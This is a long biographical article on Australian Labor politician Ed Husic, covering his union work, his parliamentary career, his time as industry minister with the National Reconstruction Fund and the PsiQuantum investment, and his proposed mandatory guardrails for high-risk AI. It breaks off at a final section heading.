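# Ed Husic: from union official to Australia's Minister for Industry and Science

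## From adviser and union official to shadow minister, 1989–2022

Ed Husic is an Australian Labor Party politician who has represented Chifley, a federal seat in outer western Sydney, since 2010. He was Minister for Industry and Science in Anthony Albanese's government from June 2022 to May 2025. As minister, he set up a A$15 billion fund to invest in manufacturing, backed a disputed public investment in a quantum computing company and proposed Australia's first mandatory rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people's rights, safety or livelihoods. He was the first Muslim elected to the federal Parliament, and he and Anne Aly were Australia's first two Muslim federal ministers. His career shows fairly clearly how Labor hands out power. He needed 15 years and three attempts to get into Parliament, and he has twice lost a frontbench place because his faction had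 more claimants than positions.

### How Labor fills its front bench

The front bench consists of ministers and their opposition counterparts, the shadow ministers, who each follow and speak on one area of government. All other members of Parliament sit on the backbench. A Labor politician usually starts in a local party branch and often works for a member of Parliament or a union before seeking preselection, the party's contest to choose its candidate for a seat. Local members vote in these contests, but state and national officials can step in, so a candidate needs allies among them, many of whom come from unions affiliated to the party.

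Labor's factions are organised groups, chiefly the Left and the Right, each with state branches, that bargain over party and ministerial posts. Husic belongs to the Right in New South Wales. Once elected, he joined the caucus, which consists of all Labor members of the federal Parliament. The caucus elects the front bench, though the factions normally settle the names beforehand, dividing the places roughly by their size and by state. The leader then decides who gets which job. Kevin Rudd took over the choice of front benchers when he became prime minister in 2007, and the caucus took it back in 2013.

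### Early jobs and a first attempt at a seat

Born in Sydney in 1970 to Bosnian Muslim immigrants, Husic went to public schools in Blacktown and studied communications at the University of Western Sydney. He joined Labor in 1989. Accounts differ on the dates of his early jobs; his official Parliament of Australia biography, *Hon Ed Husic MP*, has the fullest list. He was secretary of the party's Blacktown branch from 1991 to 2004 and of the council linking the branches in the neighbouring federal seat of Greenway from 1995 to 1998.

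Roger Price, then the member for Chifley and parliamentary secretary for defence (a junior post assisting a minister), hired Husic as an assistant adviser in 1991. In his *First Speech* to Parliament, Husic (2010) thanked Price for giving a job to "a 21-year-old who knew everything". Husic left in 1993 for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, then returned to politics in 1994 as an assistant adviser to the federal communications minister. The minister's portfolio covered Australia Post and Telstra, the two employers Husic would later bargain with.

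In 1995, aged 25, he sought preselection in Greenway and failed, according to *Faith in politics*, a long profile for the broadcaster SBS (Wendt, 2017). Labor lost government the next year, and Husic moved to the Communications, Electrical and Plumbing Union (CEPU), where he was an official and a divisional vice-president until 1999. He then took a corporate job, a less usual step for an aspiring Labor candidate. He was corporate affairs manager at Integral Energy, an electricity supplier, until 2004, and had to explain blackouts to angry customers.

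### The Greenway campaign, 2004

Labor chose Husic as its candidate for Greenway at the 2004 federal election. The party had held the seat since its creation in 1984, but Husic lost to the Liberal candidate, Louise Markus, a social worker from the nearby Hillsong church. During the campaign, voters had received a leaflet made to look like official Labor material. It described Husic as a devout Muslim and included the line "Ed is working hard to get a better deal for Islam in Greenway."

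Labor accused the Liberals of organising the leaflets, and the Liberals denied it. Albanese returned to the accusation after the 2007 election, when police were moving against five Liberal figures over a racist leaflet in Lindsay, another western Sydney seat. He described Greenway as the first case in a pattern. The similarity suggests a link but does not show who printed the 2004 leaflet. Husic did not claim that Markus had any part in it.

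It is also unclear whether the leaflet decided the result. Husic told Wendt that he did not believe he had lost "solely because of my religion". Crikey (2005), a political news site, repeated its pre-election assessment that Greenway's margin had tended to follow Labor's statewide result and that the seat had already become marginal in 1996 and 2001. Australian voters rank the candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, each ballot passes to the voter's next choice. In the official count, the Australian Electoral Commission's *Virtual Tally Room* (2005), almost 84 per cent of Greens ballots flowed to Husic. The ballots for One Nation, a party hostile to immigration, numbered about a thousand and split only 57 to 43 in favour of Markus. These figures do not show how many people the leaflet put off voting Labor in the first place.

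Husic took the defeat badly. He had called himself "non-practising" during the campaign to put voters at ease, and later told Wendt it was the dumbest thing he had said in public life. In October 2005 he spoke to the Sydney Institute, a policy forum, about whether a Muslim could win an Australian seat. Crikey reported him as saying that the test for a candidate "should not focus on religion". By then he was a political adviser again, as chief of staff to David Campbell, a New South Wales minister whose responsibilities included regional development and small business. He held that job until 2006.

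### Leading the communications union, 2006–2010

From 2006 Husic was national president of the CEPU and secretary of its Communications Division, which represented postal and telecommunications workers. The division's membership fell 17 per cent in the year to March 2009, from 31,958 to 26,383, according to its annual return in Fair Work Australia's *Lodgement of Financial Statements and Accounts* (2009). He also sat on the board of Australia Post's superannuation (pension) scheme.

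His dispute with Telstra, the former state telephone monopoly, was over whether it would make a collective agreement with unions. Its managers called off talks in 2008. The CEPU warned that this endangered the pay and conditions of around 32,000 workers, more than 20,000 of whom were on individual contracts soon to expire. Strikes and other stoppages followed. When David Thodey became Telstra's chief executive in 2009, Husic asked him to bargain in good faith, review the business risk from job cuts and keep the skills the company would need for the National Broadband Network, the government's new high-speed internet system. iTnews' *Union starts lobbying Telstra chief* also quotes Husic as saying that Thodey's predecessor, Sol Trujillo, had "left it in a mess".

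Thodey wrote to staff promising fair negotiations, but Husic dismissed the letter as a "self-gratifying gesture", according to iTnews. Telstra then agreed to formal talks, and in June the union's executive voted unanimously to suspend industrial action. "The CEPU wants to play its part in making this happen," Husic said in CEPU's *Creating the best environment for EA talks* (2009). On 1 July he and other union leaders signed a statement of principles with Thodey. The statement, released by Telstra (2009), recognised the unions' role, provided for senior representatives to meet at least once a year and committed both sides to seek an agreement "as soon as practicable", but included no pay rise or deadline. A new Fair Work Act, which made good-faith bargaining part of the law, took effect the same day, so the union's pressure was probably not the only reason Telstra changed its mind.

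The longest-running issue at Australia Post was its treatment of injured staff. The company sent them to doctors it paid, and it gave managers bonuses partly for limiting the number of injuries that led to lost work time. Husic argued that, together, these practices pushed people back to work before they had recovered. "Post's system is aimed at producing healthy stats – not healthy workers," he said in CEPU's *Putting spotlight on Post's sick policies* (2009), when two senators moved to set up an inquiry.

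The Senate committee heard evidence from both sides. Figures discussed at an earlier Senate hearing suggested that family doctors found 95 per cent of the injured workers they saw unfit for work, while the company's doctors found 6 per cent unfit. Medical witnesses replied that an early return to suitable duties usually helps recovery. Australia Post put the injury-related bonus at no more than about A$375 a year for a manager on A$70,000. The committee accepted only part of Husic's case. It agreed with the medical witnesses that rewarding managers for getting people back to work was not wrong in itself, but it also found that some workers had been treated poorly. By then the parties had settled the bonus question themselves. In a memorandum of 19 March 2010, Australia Post agreed to remove injury targets from managers' bonuses, as Husic had campaigned for, while keeping them as a measure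 for the company as a whole.

A pay dispute ran alongside the inquiry. In December 2009 around 20,000 postal workers struck for 24 hours (CEP-Research, *Strike by 20,000 Australia Post workers delays 4 million letters*, 2009). The union wanted to protect rosters and take-home pay and win equal conditions for contractors. Australia Post had offered 4 per cent and no forced redundancies. The workplace tribunal ruled that the union's strike notices were too broad and ordered people back to work. Husic said new notices would comply with the law, but that he hoped for talks instead. On 18 December the union suspended its action for four days.

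He drew criticism from the left as well as from management. The World Socialist Web Site, which is generally hostile to union leaderships, accused the CEPU of enforcing the tribunal's orders against its own members (WSWS 2009). When Husic welcomed the March memorandum as a "great platform", WSWS (2010) described the union as taking on the job of policing the workforce. That is a loaded description of an ordinary settlement, but it does capture his method. At both companies he used stoppages to get managers to the table and called them off once talks were likely.

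### Winning Chifley

Price announced in March 2010 that he would retire, and Labor endorsed Husic for Chifley in April. The people Husic thanked in his first speech give a fair idea of whose support helps a candidate get a safe Labor seat. He thanked the party's New South Wales general secretary, Sam Dastyari, its state president and a long list of unions, and said he would not have been there without the support of Kevin Rudd, the member for Griffith. His greatest debt was to Chris Bowen, a friend from Young Labor who was by then a minister.

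He won the seat on 21 August 2010 and has held it at the five elections since. Michelle Rowland, with whom he had started a Young Labor group in her father's backyard, won Greenway back for Labor on the same day.

On 28 September Husic took his oath on his parents' Quran, the first Muslim elected to the federal Parliament to do so. In *Parliamentary Appointments*, a speech to the South Australian upper house, Wade (2013) recalled that Josh Frydenberg, a Liberal who became a close friend of Husic, took his oath on a Jewish Bible the same day.

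Husic's first speech covered schools, climate change, his parents' migration, his faith and the economy. He told the House that wages had fallen to their lowest share of national wealth while profits were at a 50-year high, and that casual work and outsourcing were weakening job security. He argued that employees needed both fair laws and firms with strong balance sheets. He objected to the phrase "market democracy", saying, "We are a democracy which operates a market economy." He later argued for active government as industry minister from much the same view of the economy.

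### The inquiry into technology prices

Husic became a government whip, one of the members who organise a party's votes in the House, in July 2011. Technology was already his main policy interest. In *Ed Husic MP, Federal Member for Chifley*, a graduation address at his old university during those years, he told engineering and computing students that the internet employed as many Australians as mining did, and that he wanted technology companies to cluster in western Sydney.

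He was also the leading advocate of a parliamentary inquiry into complaints that Australians paid far more than Americans for the same software, music and hardware. The House committee on infrastructure and communications, of which he was a member, took up the issue in 2012. When Apple, Microsoft and Adobe were reluctant to appear, the committee summonsed them to a public hearing in March 2013.

Its report, *At What Cost? IT Pricing and the Australia Tax*, came out in July 2013. The committee found that Australian buyers often paid 50 to 100 per cent more. Companies pointed to sales tax, wages, rents and the small market. The committee accepted that some of these costs were real, but these did little to explain the price of a download, which needs no shop or warehouse. It attributed much of the gap to companies charging what each national market would bear, helped by geoblocking, which detects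 where customers are and shuts them out of cheaper foreign stores.

The committee made ten recommendations. It asked the government to lift the remaining copyright restrictions on importing goods without the local rights holder's permission, to make clear that consumers may lawfully get around geoblocks, and to consider banning geoblocking as a last resort. It also recommended repealing an exemption that shielded some intellectual property licences from competition law. Labor lost office within weeks of the report, so Husic never had the chance to carry it out. Parliament repealed the exemption in 2019, after two later reviews also recommended doing so.

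### Eleven weeks in government

Labor fought over its leadership throughout this parliament. Julia Gillard had replaced Rudd as prime minister in June 2010, and Husic openly supported Rudd's return. He resigned as whip after Rudd's supporters failed to mount a successful challenge in March 2013; the parliamentary record dates his departure to 13 May. Rudd regained the leadership in June and made Husic parliamentary secretary to the Prime Minister and parliamentary secretary for broadband from 1 July.

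He was the first Muslim to serve on a federal government's front bench, and he again took the oath on the Quran. Social media users attacked him for this, calling it un-Australian. SBS (2013) reported that Tony Abbott, the Liberal opposition leader, defended him. Wade, also a Liberal, congratulated him in the South Australian Parliament.

He had little time to do anything in the post. Parliament was dissolved on 5 August for an election, and by convention a government makes no major decisions during a campaign. Labor lost on 7 September, and Husic formally left office on 18 September. He joked to Wendt about a forthcoming book on "all the achievements I was able to secure".

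### In opposition, 2013–2019

The parliamentary record lists these opposition posts:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| October 2013 – July 2016 | Shadow parliamentary secretary to the shadow treasurer |
| October 2015 – July 2016 | Shadow parliamentary secretary assisting the leader with digital innovation and start-ups |
| July 2016 – August 2018 | Shadow minister for employment services and workforce participation, with "future of work" added in October 2016 |
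| October 2016 – June 2019 | Shadow minister for the digital economy |
| August 2018 – June 2019 | Shadow minister for human services |
| November 2020 – January 2021 | Shadow minister for agriculture and resources |
| January 2021 – May 2022 | Shadow minister for industry and innovation |

Husic took on the start-ups role as Labor was trying to show an interest in young technology firms. The party's main offer to founders was a "Startup Year", which would let students borrow on the same terms as for a degree while they developed a business at a university. Labor legislated the scheme in 2023.

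As shadow minister, Husic argued that governments should plan for automation before jobs disappeared. "It's better for us to actually prepare," he told an automation conference in November 2018, as quoted in The Junction's *Ed Husic, Breaking Barriers in Politics and Technology*, a profile written before the 2019 election. He thought government made too little use of technology, which he attributed to a shortage of skills, worry about jobs and unsettled ethical questions. He returned to the ethical questions later in his work on AI, but in these years he spoke mainly about automation and employment.

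Husic was uneasy about an encryption law that Labor helped to pass in December 2018. The party dropped its amendments and voted for the bill, which let security agencies ask, and in some cases compel, companies to help them reach encrypted data. Husic accepted that the agencies needed some power of this kind, but he told Parliament that encryption was "also about economic security". He said that customers had to be able to trust digital firms with their information, and that foreign investors were starting to see Australia as a less attractive place to do business.

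Inside the party, Husic had a reputation for saying what he thought. "He'll get up in caucus, and he doesn't care who he annoys," Bowen told Wendt. The clearest example was his opposition to Sydney's second airport, at Badgerys Creek in western Sydney. Albanese championed the airport and most of Labor agreed. Husic called it a "scam", disputed the promise of local jobs and worked against it with members of the rival Left.

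### Standing aside for Keneally, and the return

Labor unexpectedly lost the May 2019 election. Albanese, from the Left, became leader unopposed and wanted Kristina Keneally on his front bench. Keneally, a senator and former premier of New South Wales, belonged to the same state Right group as Husic. The group had already filled its share of front-bench places, so she could join only if another of its members left. Husic announced that he would not stand again for the front bench and would support her instead. The two were friends, and he presented the decision as his own. His shadow posts ended on 2 June.

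He spent the next 17 months on the backbench and was deputy chair of the House communications committee for part of that time. When the government relaxed Australia Post's delivery obligations in 2020, his old postal workers' union, now called the CWU, praised him and Albanese for forcing the House to take up the issue. That October he said his chances of ever leading the party depended on Australians getting past their worries about Islam.

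Joel Fitzgibbon quit the shadow cabinet in November 2020 after a long argument with colleagues over climate policy. His place stayed with his faction, the New South Wales Right, and went to Husic. Husic took over Fitzgibbon's agriculture and resources portfolio, an odd fit for a member from suburban Sydney, and kept it for 11 weeks. In January 2021 Albanese moved him to industry and innovation, which was much closer to what he had been talking about for a decade. Labor announced its plan for a A$15 billion manufacturing fund two months later.

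Labor won the May 2022 election. On 1 June, Husic entered cabinet as Minister for Industry and Science, and Anne Aly, a Labor member from Western Australia, joined the ministry. They were the first Muslims to become federal ministers.

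## Minister for Industry and Science: the manufacturing fund and the quantum computer deal

Husic's department covered industry, science and resources, although a separate minister, Madeleine King, handled resources. He was also responsible for CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Space Agency. He depended on colleagues for anything expensive. Large new commitments needed cabinet's agreement, and Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, drew up the budget and was responsible for tax law, including the tax offset that is the main federal support for business research. When Labor grouped its industry policies under the name Future Made in Australia in 2024, it put the "front door" for investors with very large proposals in the Treasury portfolio rather than Husic's.

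He shared responsibility for the manufacturing fund with the finance minister, Katy Gallagher. A public body, the National Reconstruction Fund Corporation (NRFC), runs the fund. According to NRFC's *Our governance*, the industry minister administers the fund's Act. The two ministers jointly appoint the board, declare which parts of the economy the fund may invest in and issue an investment mandate, a set of standing directions on matters such as returns and limits on cheap loans. Only the board can choose investments, and the ministers cannot use the mandate to order a particular one.

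### Setting up the fund

Husic announced the National Reconstruction Fund as government policy on 25 October 2022, with Labor's first budget. *Design and Establishment of the National Reconstruction Fund Corporation* (2025), a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes how officials designed the fund. The officials compared more than 80 existing support programs and found possible gaps in funding for companies that were testing a product commercially or trying to expand production. The fund was meant to help fill such gaps with loans, guarantees and share purchases. Unlike a grant program, it is expected to recover its money, and it must earn a positive return across its investments.

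It can invest in seven priority areas:

- value-adding in resources, such as refining minerals in Australia
- processing of farm, forest and fishery products
- transport
- medical science
- renewable energy and other technology that cuts emissions
- defence
- "enabling capabilities", a broad category under which the fund has bought shares in semiconductor and aerospace companies

The NRFC's *Corporate Plan* (2025) lists funding targets the government set within these areas, including A$1.5 billion for medical manufacturing, A$1 billion each for resources, critical technologies and advanced manufacturing, and A$500 million for agriculture, forestry, fisheries, food and fibre.

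Labor lacked a Senate majority, and the Liberal–National opposition voted against the bill. It passed in March 2023 with support from the Greens and crossbench members, after amendments that included a ban on investing in coal and gas extraction or native forest logging. The fund began operating on 18 September 2023. The government credited A$5 billion to its account that day and must credit the other A$10 billion before 2 July 2029. The fund must still request money as it needs it, and a minister must authorise each payment.

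Labor had promised before the election to model the fund on the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned green investor with an independent board. Officials advised ministers that a separate corporation was the most effective way to meet the fund's aims. It also had a political advantage. Labor had attacked the previous government for steering sports grants towards seats it wanted to win, and that charge would be harder to bring against Labor if ministers did not pick the fund's recipients. But Husic had to answer for the fund's progress without being able to speed up a deal.

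The fund was slow to invest. It announced its first investments on 19 November 2024, 14 months after it opened and more than two years after Husic announced it. These were a A$100 million partnership with Resource Capital Funds, a mining investment firm, which included A$40 million for Russell Mineral Equipment, a maker of mining machinery. In September 2022, officials had warned the government that similar funds had taken a long time to invest when nobody had worked early on finding suitable projects. The officials started such work, but the fund still took six to nine months to assess and approve the investments that ANAO later examined.

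### The Auditor-General's findings

The ANAO published its audit in June 2025, a month after Husic left the ministry. The auditors examined whether the design process had worked, the governance was sound and the arrangements for managing the money were effective. They did not judge whether the investments were good, which would have been difficult so early.

They rated the design, the part for which Husic's department was most directly responsible, "largely effective". The department had studied earlier funds, consulted widely and given the government sound advice, though officials had not documented the checks on one board member or told the people they consulted what happened to their suggestions.

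The auditors were more critical of the corporation itself, rating its fund arrangements only "partly effective", chiefly because the board had approved investments before finalising its investment strategy. The procedures for checking companies, weighing risks and deciding when to offer cheaper terms than a commercial lender also had gaps. Outside firms had helped to vet investments without signing confidentiality agreements or declaring conflicts of interest. The board had not seen the fund's embargo register, which lists companies the fund has inside information about so that board members can avoid trading those companies' shares by mistake.

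Some of this is probably because the corporation was new and its leadership unsettled, with two permanent and two acting chief executive appointments in its first 16 months. But it also reported completing its "core" policies in 2023–24 without defining which ones were core, and ANAO counted 39 policies and related documents still outstanding at the end of that year.

ANAO made seven recommendations, all to the corporation or its board:

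1. Establish a financial strategy.
2. Have the audit committee review all performance reporting.
3. Finish the investment strategy and the plan for dealing with stakeholders, and evaluate both.
4. Obtain conflict declarations and confidentiality agreements from suppliers.
5. Tell the board about the risks connected with the embargo register.
6. Complete the investment procedures and set minimum standards for checks.
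7. Make sure that investments comply with the law and that staff keep proper records.

The corporation agreed to all seven recommendations and said it had already completed some of the work. It pointed out that the audit began less than a year after the fund opened, and welcomed the finding that its governance was "largely sound". In its reply, the finance department described both implementation and governance as "largely effective", a more favourable assessment than the auditors gave.

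By 31 May 2025, the fund had announced nine investments worth A$434.5 million. This was 79 per cent of its A$550 million target for the financial year, with a month to go, but about 3 per cent of its full A$15 billion and less than 9 per cent of the A$5 billion already in its account. For most of Husic's time as minister, the fund had legislation, a board and money but no investments. Any effect it has on manufacturing will come mostly from decisions made after he left.

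### The fund since Husic left

The fund's investment has sped up considerably. NRFC's *Quarterly Investment Report* (2026) lists six ordinary investments between April and June 2026, totalling A$435.2 million, slightly more than everything the fund had announced by May 2025. More than half of that was a A$245 million defence loan in Western Australia. This appears to be the loan to help the shipbuilder Austal build a factory for army landing craft, reported in Australian Defence Magazine's *NRFC invests in Austal Landing Craft Heavy* (2026). In the same quarter, the fund also provided A$430 million to banks to make zero-interest loans under a separate program.

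*澳国家投资基金今年拟投20亿，重点布局量子科技、航空航天等领域* (2026), a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界, reported that the fund invested A$1.7 billion in 22 companies in 2025 and returned 7.7 per cent, above its long-term target of 6 to 7 per cent. David Gall, the fund's chief executive, said that selling some shares in the lithium producer Liontown Resources had helped the result. He warned against using it as a benchmark, because short-term returns are not the fund's main aim. He expected to invest more than A$2 billion in 2026.

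As the fund has lent faster, people have argued about which companies deserve the loans. It lent A$45 million to Arnott's, a biscuit maker owned by the American private equity firm KKR, and A$36 million to the company behind Four'N Twenty meat pies, which also has a foreign private equity owner. Gall replied that the loans were not subsidies, because both companies were paying commercial rates, and that they would protect jobs and help Australian brands to export. This addresses the complaint about subsidies, but the fund is also supposed to avoid displacing private lenders, and a well-known food company able to pay commercial rates might have found a bank willing to lend. ANAO had already said that the fund should document more consistently how its investments attracted private money without crowding it out.

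Other choices carry more risk. On 3 December 2026, *Reconstruction fund backs Hunter Valley green hydrogen plans of explosives giant* (Shteyman, 2026) reported a A$150 million loan for green hydrogen, a technology that has so far struggled to cut heavy industry's emissions at scale. A private lender would be more likely to hesitate over such a project, which makes it easier to argue for a public fund, but also easier to argue that the fund could lose money.

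In April 2026, Gallagher and Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, used their power as ministers to change the fund's instructions, issuing a new investment mandate and new priority-area directions. In the NRFC's *Statement of Intent* (2026), the board told them that it had set up three additional funds, for economic resilience, net zero and forestry. It understood the changes as supporting these funds rather than redirecting its main investments, but cautioned that cheaper loans could limit short-term returns.

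### The PsiQuantum investment

The quantum computing deal followed a separate process. The federal money came through Export Finance Australia, a government lender in the trade portfolio, and the decision rested with cabinet rather than an independent board.

PsiQuantum is a Californian company, co-founded by the Australian physicist Jeremy O'Brien, that wants to build a quantum computer using particles of light. An ordinary computer works with bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses quantum states that can combine the two. This should allow it to solve some problems, such as simulating molecules, that would take an ordinary computer far too long. Quantum states are easily disturbed, so a useful machine has to correct its own errors as it runs, which engineers call fault tolerance. Nobody had built such a machine on a useful scale when Husic was considering the proposal, and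 physicists disagreed about which type of hardware would reach that scale first.

Husic met the company on 14 October 2022, and it made an unsolicited proposal to the government in November. After another meeting in December, he agreed to formal due diligence, a detailed check of the company and its plans. He visited its headquarters the next month to say the government was committed to assessing the proposal. The industry department hired lawyers for the work in June 2023.

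The government looked for alternatives only after this. On 11 August 2023 it emailed selected quantum companies, inviting them to submit expressions of interest within four weeks. PsiQuantum was not part of this process, which closed on 11 September. The finance department advised its minister on the commercial terms of the PsiQuantum deal on 29 September. On 30 April 2024 the federal and Queensland governments announced that they would put about A$940 million into the company through shares, grants and loans, split roughly equally between the two governments. In return PsiQuantum would build its computer in Brisbane.

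Paul Fletcher, the opposition's science spokesman, accused the government of building the process around one company and suggested that it might have been a "sham". His letters asking the Auditor-General to investigate are reproduced in ANAO's *Referral of Australian Government's Investment in PsiQuantum* (2024). He said PsiQuantum had about nine months to develop its proposal in talks with officials, while its rivals got four weeks. The rivals also had to sign a confidentiality agreement, could not approach officials and did not know how much money was available. Export Finance Australia started work on the PsiQuantum funding in September, before officials had finished assessing the other companies' responses.

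Many of his dates come from documents released under freedom of information law. They are fairly strong evidence that the competition was uneven, but they do not prove that ministers had already made up their minds. A government that receives an unsolicited offer will normally study it before asking whether anyone else could do the job, and preparing the finance for a deal this large takes time even if it later falls through. But asking for other bids is only useful if a rival has some chance of winning. It is hard to see how a small company could have prepared a serious bid for most of a billion dollars in four weeks without knowing the sum.

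Fletcher also objected to the size of the investment. He argued that other governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, had spread smaller amounts across several quantum technologies. Britain had also invested in PsiQuantum, but by his estimate only about a fifth as much as Australia. He said the industry department had at first advised against funding the company. He asked why the government had not applied its National Interest Framework, a test for spending under Future Made in Australia. This objection was weaker because the government published the framework in the May 2024 budget, two weeks after announcing the deal. He also raised possible conflicts of interest involving lobbyists who had worked for other ministers and a friendship between one of Husic's advisers and an employee of a PsiQuantum investor. He raised these as questions and gave no evidence that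 either connection had affected the decision.

Husic said he would welcome an audit, responding "Bring it on" in The Australian. Fletcher promptly cited the remark in a second letter to the Auditor-General. Rona Mellor, the acting Auditor-General, replied on 26 August 2024 that her office would add a possible audit of government investment vehicles to its program, and that this might include PsiQuantum. She did not promise to investigate the deal.

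An internal audit, reported in September 2025, found the process "appropriate", with minor faults in record-keeping and in planning the market test. That supports Husic against the more serious accusations. But an internal audit is less independent than one by the Auditor-General, and the planning of the market test was close to Fletcher's main complaint. The audit could not establish whether PsiQuantum's technology would work. The Brisbane computer was due to be running by the end of 2027, according to the timetable announced in 2024.

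According to Fletcher, Australian quantum companies that asked for dedicated funding in 2023 were told to compete for money from the National Reconstruction Fund. The fund has since invested in two of the companies he named as overlooked, Diraq and Silicon Quantum Computing. So the government ended up backing several types of quantum computer, though it made its largest commitment first and to a company based overseas.

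### Quantum strategy, research and space

Husic released the National Quantum Strategy on 3 May 2023, while his department was examining PsiQuantum's proposal. His office had received a draft, with input from the Chief Scientist, the previous December. The strategy called for investment in a range of quantum technologies, and Fletcher argued that the PsiQuantum deal contradicted it. The two could coexist in principle, but the size of the sum promised to one company made the strategy's broader approach look less important.

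Husic's main step on research and development was to start a review. The May 2024 budget promised an examination of the whole system, from universities to business research, and he gave the job to a panel led by Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla. The panel had not reported by the time he left office. In June 2023 the government cancelled a A$1.2 billion space program, announced by its predecessor, to build four Earth observation satellites, and gave the state of the budget as a reason.

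### The complaint about Treasury

In June 2025, a few weeks after losing the ministry, Husic told an AI conference that Treasury "hard heads" had limited Australia's technology development, the technology news site InnovationAus reported. Treasury economists have traditionally been wary of industry support because they think it can draw money and workers away from businesses that would make better use of them. Husic had argued for a more active government since his first speech, so the disagreement was real, but he had also just been demoted and no longer had to defend cabinet's decisions. His record only partly supports him. The satellite program was cut to save money, but cabinet also approved a A$15 billion fund and a very large bet on a single quantum company. The fund's slow start had more to do with a shortage of ready projects and the time its managers took to organise themselves than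 with Treasury.

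## The proposed rules for high-risk AI

Australia had no general law on AI when Husic became minister. Companies that used AI had to obey general privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws, and a few regulators, such as the medical devices regulator, had rules for software. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 1 June 2023 Husic published a discussion paper to find out whether existing laws were enough.

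### From discussion paper to proposals

About 500 organisations and individuals responded. The Australian Human Rights Commission pointed to software that had marked down women applying for engineering jobs. Women with Disabilities Australia was worried that systems for predicting criminal behaviour undermined the presumption of innocence. Australia had published voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, but most respondents thought these were no longer enough for high-risk uses, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

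Husic represented Australia at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Australia joined the European Union and 27 other countries in signing a declaration that AI should be safe, trustworthy and centred on people. The declaration had no legal force, but the summit seems to have made an impression on Husic. He recalled it the next year in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, saying that governments had long been permissive about technology but "those days are well and truly over".

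The government published an interim response in January 2024. It accepted that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm in high-risk settings, and said it would largely leave alone low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather. In February Husic appointed a temporary expert group to advise on mandatory rules. The group included members from law, ethics and technology, as well as people with knowledge of Indigenous values.

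On 5 September 2024 Husic released two documents. The proposals paper set out ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and opened four weeks of consultation. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave businesses ten guardrails they could follow straight away. The first nine matched the proposed mandatory ones, but the tenth asked organisations to consult the people an AI system might affect rather than certify their compliance.

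### What counted as high-risk

The department proposed two categories of high-risk AI. The first depended on how an organisation meant to use a system, or could foresee others using it. The organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly important, such as access to housing or credit
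- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

A sixth principle was how severe and widespread the harm would be, including how likely it was and how well the organisation had reduced it. It was meant to exclude minor risks. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. A rostering system would fall in between, because it could disadvantage employees with children if it ignored their caring duties.

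The EU and Canada had instead listed particular high-risk uses. A list is easier for a business to check, but it can include harmless uses and miss new ones. The department preferred principles but asked whether people wanted a list as well. It also asked whether the government should ban some uses, as the EU had.

The second category was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. Nobody can foresee everything these models might do, so the department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them. This was stricter than the EU's approach, which puts some duties on every general-purpose model and adds more for those posing "systemic risk". The definition covered small, fairly weak models as well as the most powerful ones. Aware of this problem, the department asked whether to set a threshold, perhaps based on the computation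 used in training, or to apply only some of the guardrails to some models.

### The ten guardrails

The duties fell on developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. Husic's own example of high-risk AI was hiring. If a software company sold a program for ranking job applicants and a retailer used it to fill vacancies, the guardrails would divide the work roughly as follows:

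| Guardrail | Software company (developer) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for compliance and how it trains staff | Publish who oversees the program in use |
| 2. Risk management | Work out whom the program could harm and reduce the risk before selling it | Follow the instructions and manage risks particular to its own hiring |
| 3. Data | Check that training data is lawful, secure and representative, and record its origins | Do the same for any data it adds |
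| 4. Testing | Test the program before sale, then keep improving it | Watch for new problems |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the program so that people can understand it and intervene | Train recruiters to judge its results |
| 6. Informing people | Make AI-generated content possible to label, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI is helping to decide |
| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Give rejected applicants a way to complain |
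| 8. Sharing information | Explain the program's data, abilities and limits to the retailer | Report serious failures to the software company |
| 9. Records | Keep records of design, data and testing | Keep records of how it used the program |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the program complies before releasing it | Possibly arrange a new assessment if it retrains the program |

Amazon had already abandoned a recruiting program because it favoured men. A program like this can learn the preference from records of past hiring, which the retailer may never see. Guardrails 3 and 4 would therefore require the software company to look for bias in its data and test the results for different groups. If the company missed something, guardrail 7 would give rejected applicants someone to complain to and enough information to do so sensibly. Guardrail 6 mattered because applicants who did not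 know about the program would have no reason to complain.

Developers of general-purpose models would also have to test them adversarially, by trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and tell the government when they were training very large models that might develop dangerous abilities. They and their customers would have to make their "best efforts" to ensure that people could detect AI-generated text, images and sound. The department chose this looser standard because watermarking, which hides a detectable mark in the content, was still unreliable.

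The value of the tenth guardrail would depend on who did the assessment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open whether this would be a regulator, an outside firm or the developer itself, partly because Australia might not have enough qualified assessors. A job applicant would have less reason to trust a developer's own certificate than an independent one. The department also worried about the cost of record-keeping for small businesses and suggested letting them keep simpler records.

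### Three legal routes

Parliament could have given the guardrails legal force in three ways.

The first option was to amend existing laws one at a time. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But each regulator might define high-risk AI differently or put the work off, and many existing laws allowed action only after harm had occurred. Workplace or anti-discrimination law might have covered the hiring program, but not necessarily the company that built it.

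The second route, framework legislation, would make the rules more consistent by putting the definitions and guardrails in one place. They would be enforceable only once Parliament had amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would still enforce them, with the same limits on their powers.

The third was an AI Act, a single law covering the whole economy and enforced by an independent regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one. It would apply directly to developers, except where existing laws, such as those on medical devices, already did the same job. Its main drawbacks were the time and money needed to set up the regulator and the risk of overlap with other rules. The department did not recommend an option, but by its analysis only an AI Act would cover developers across the whole economy.

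### Husic's case for the guardrails

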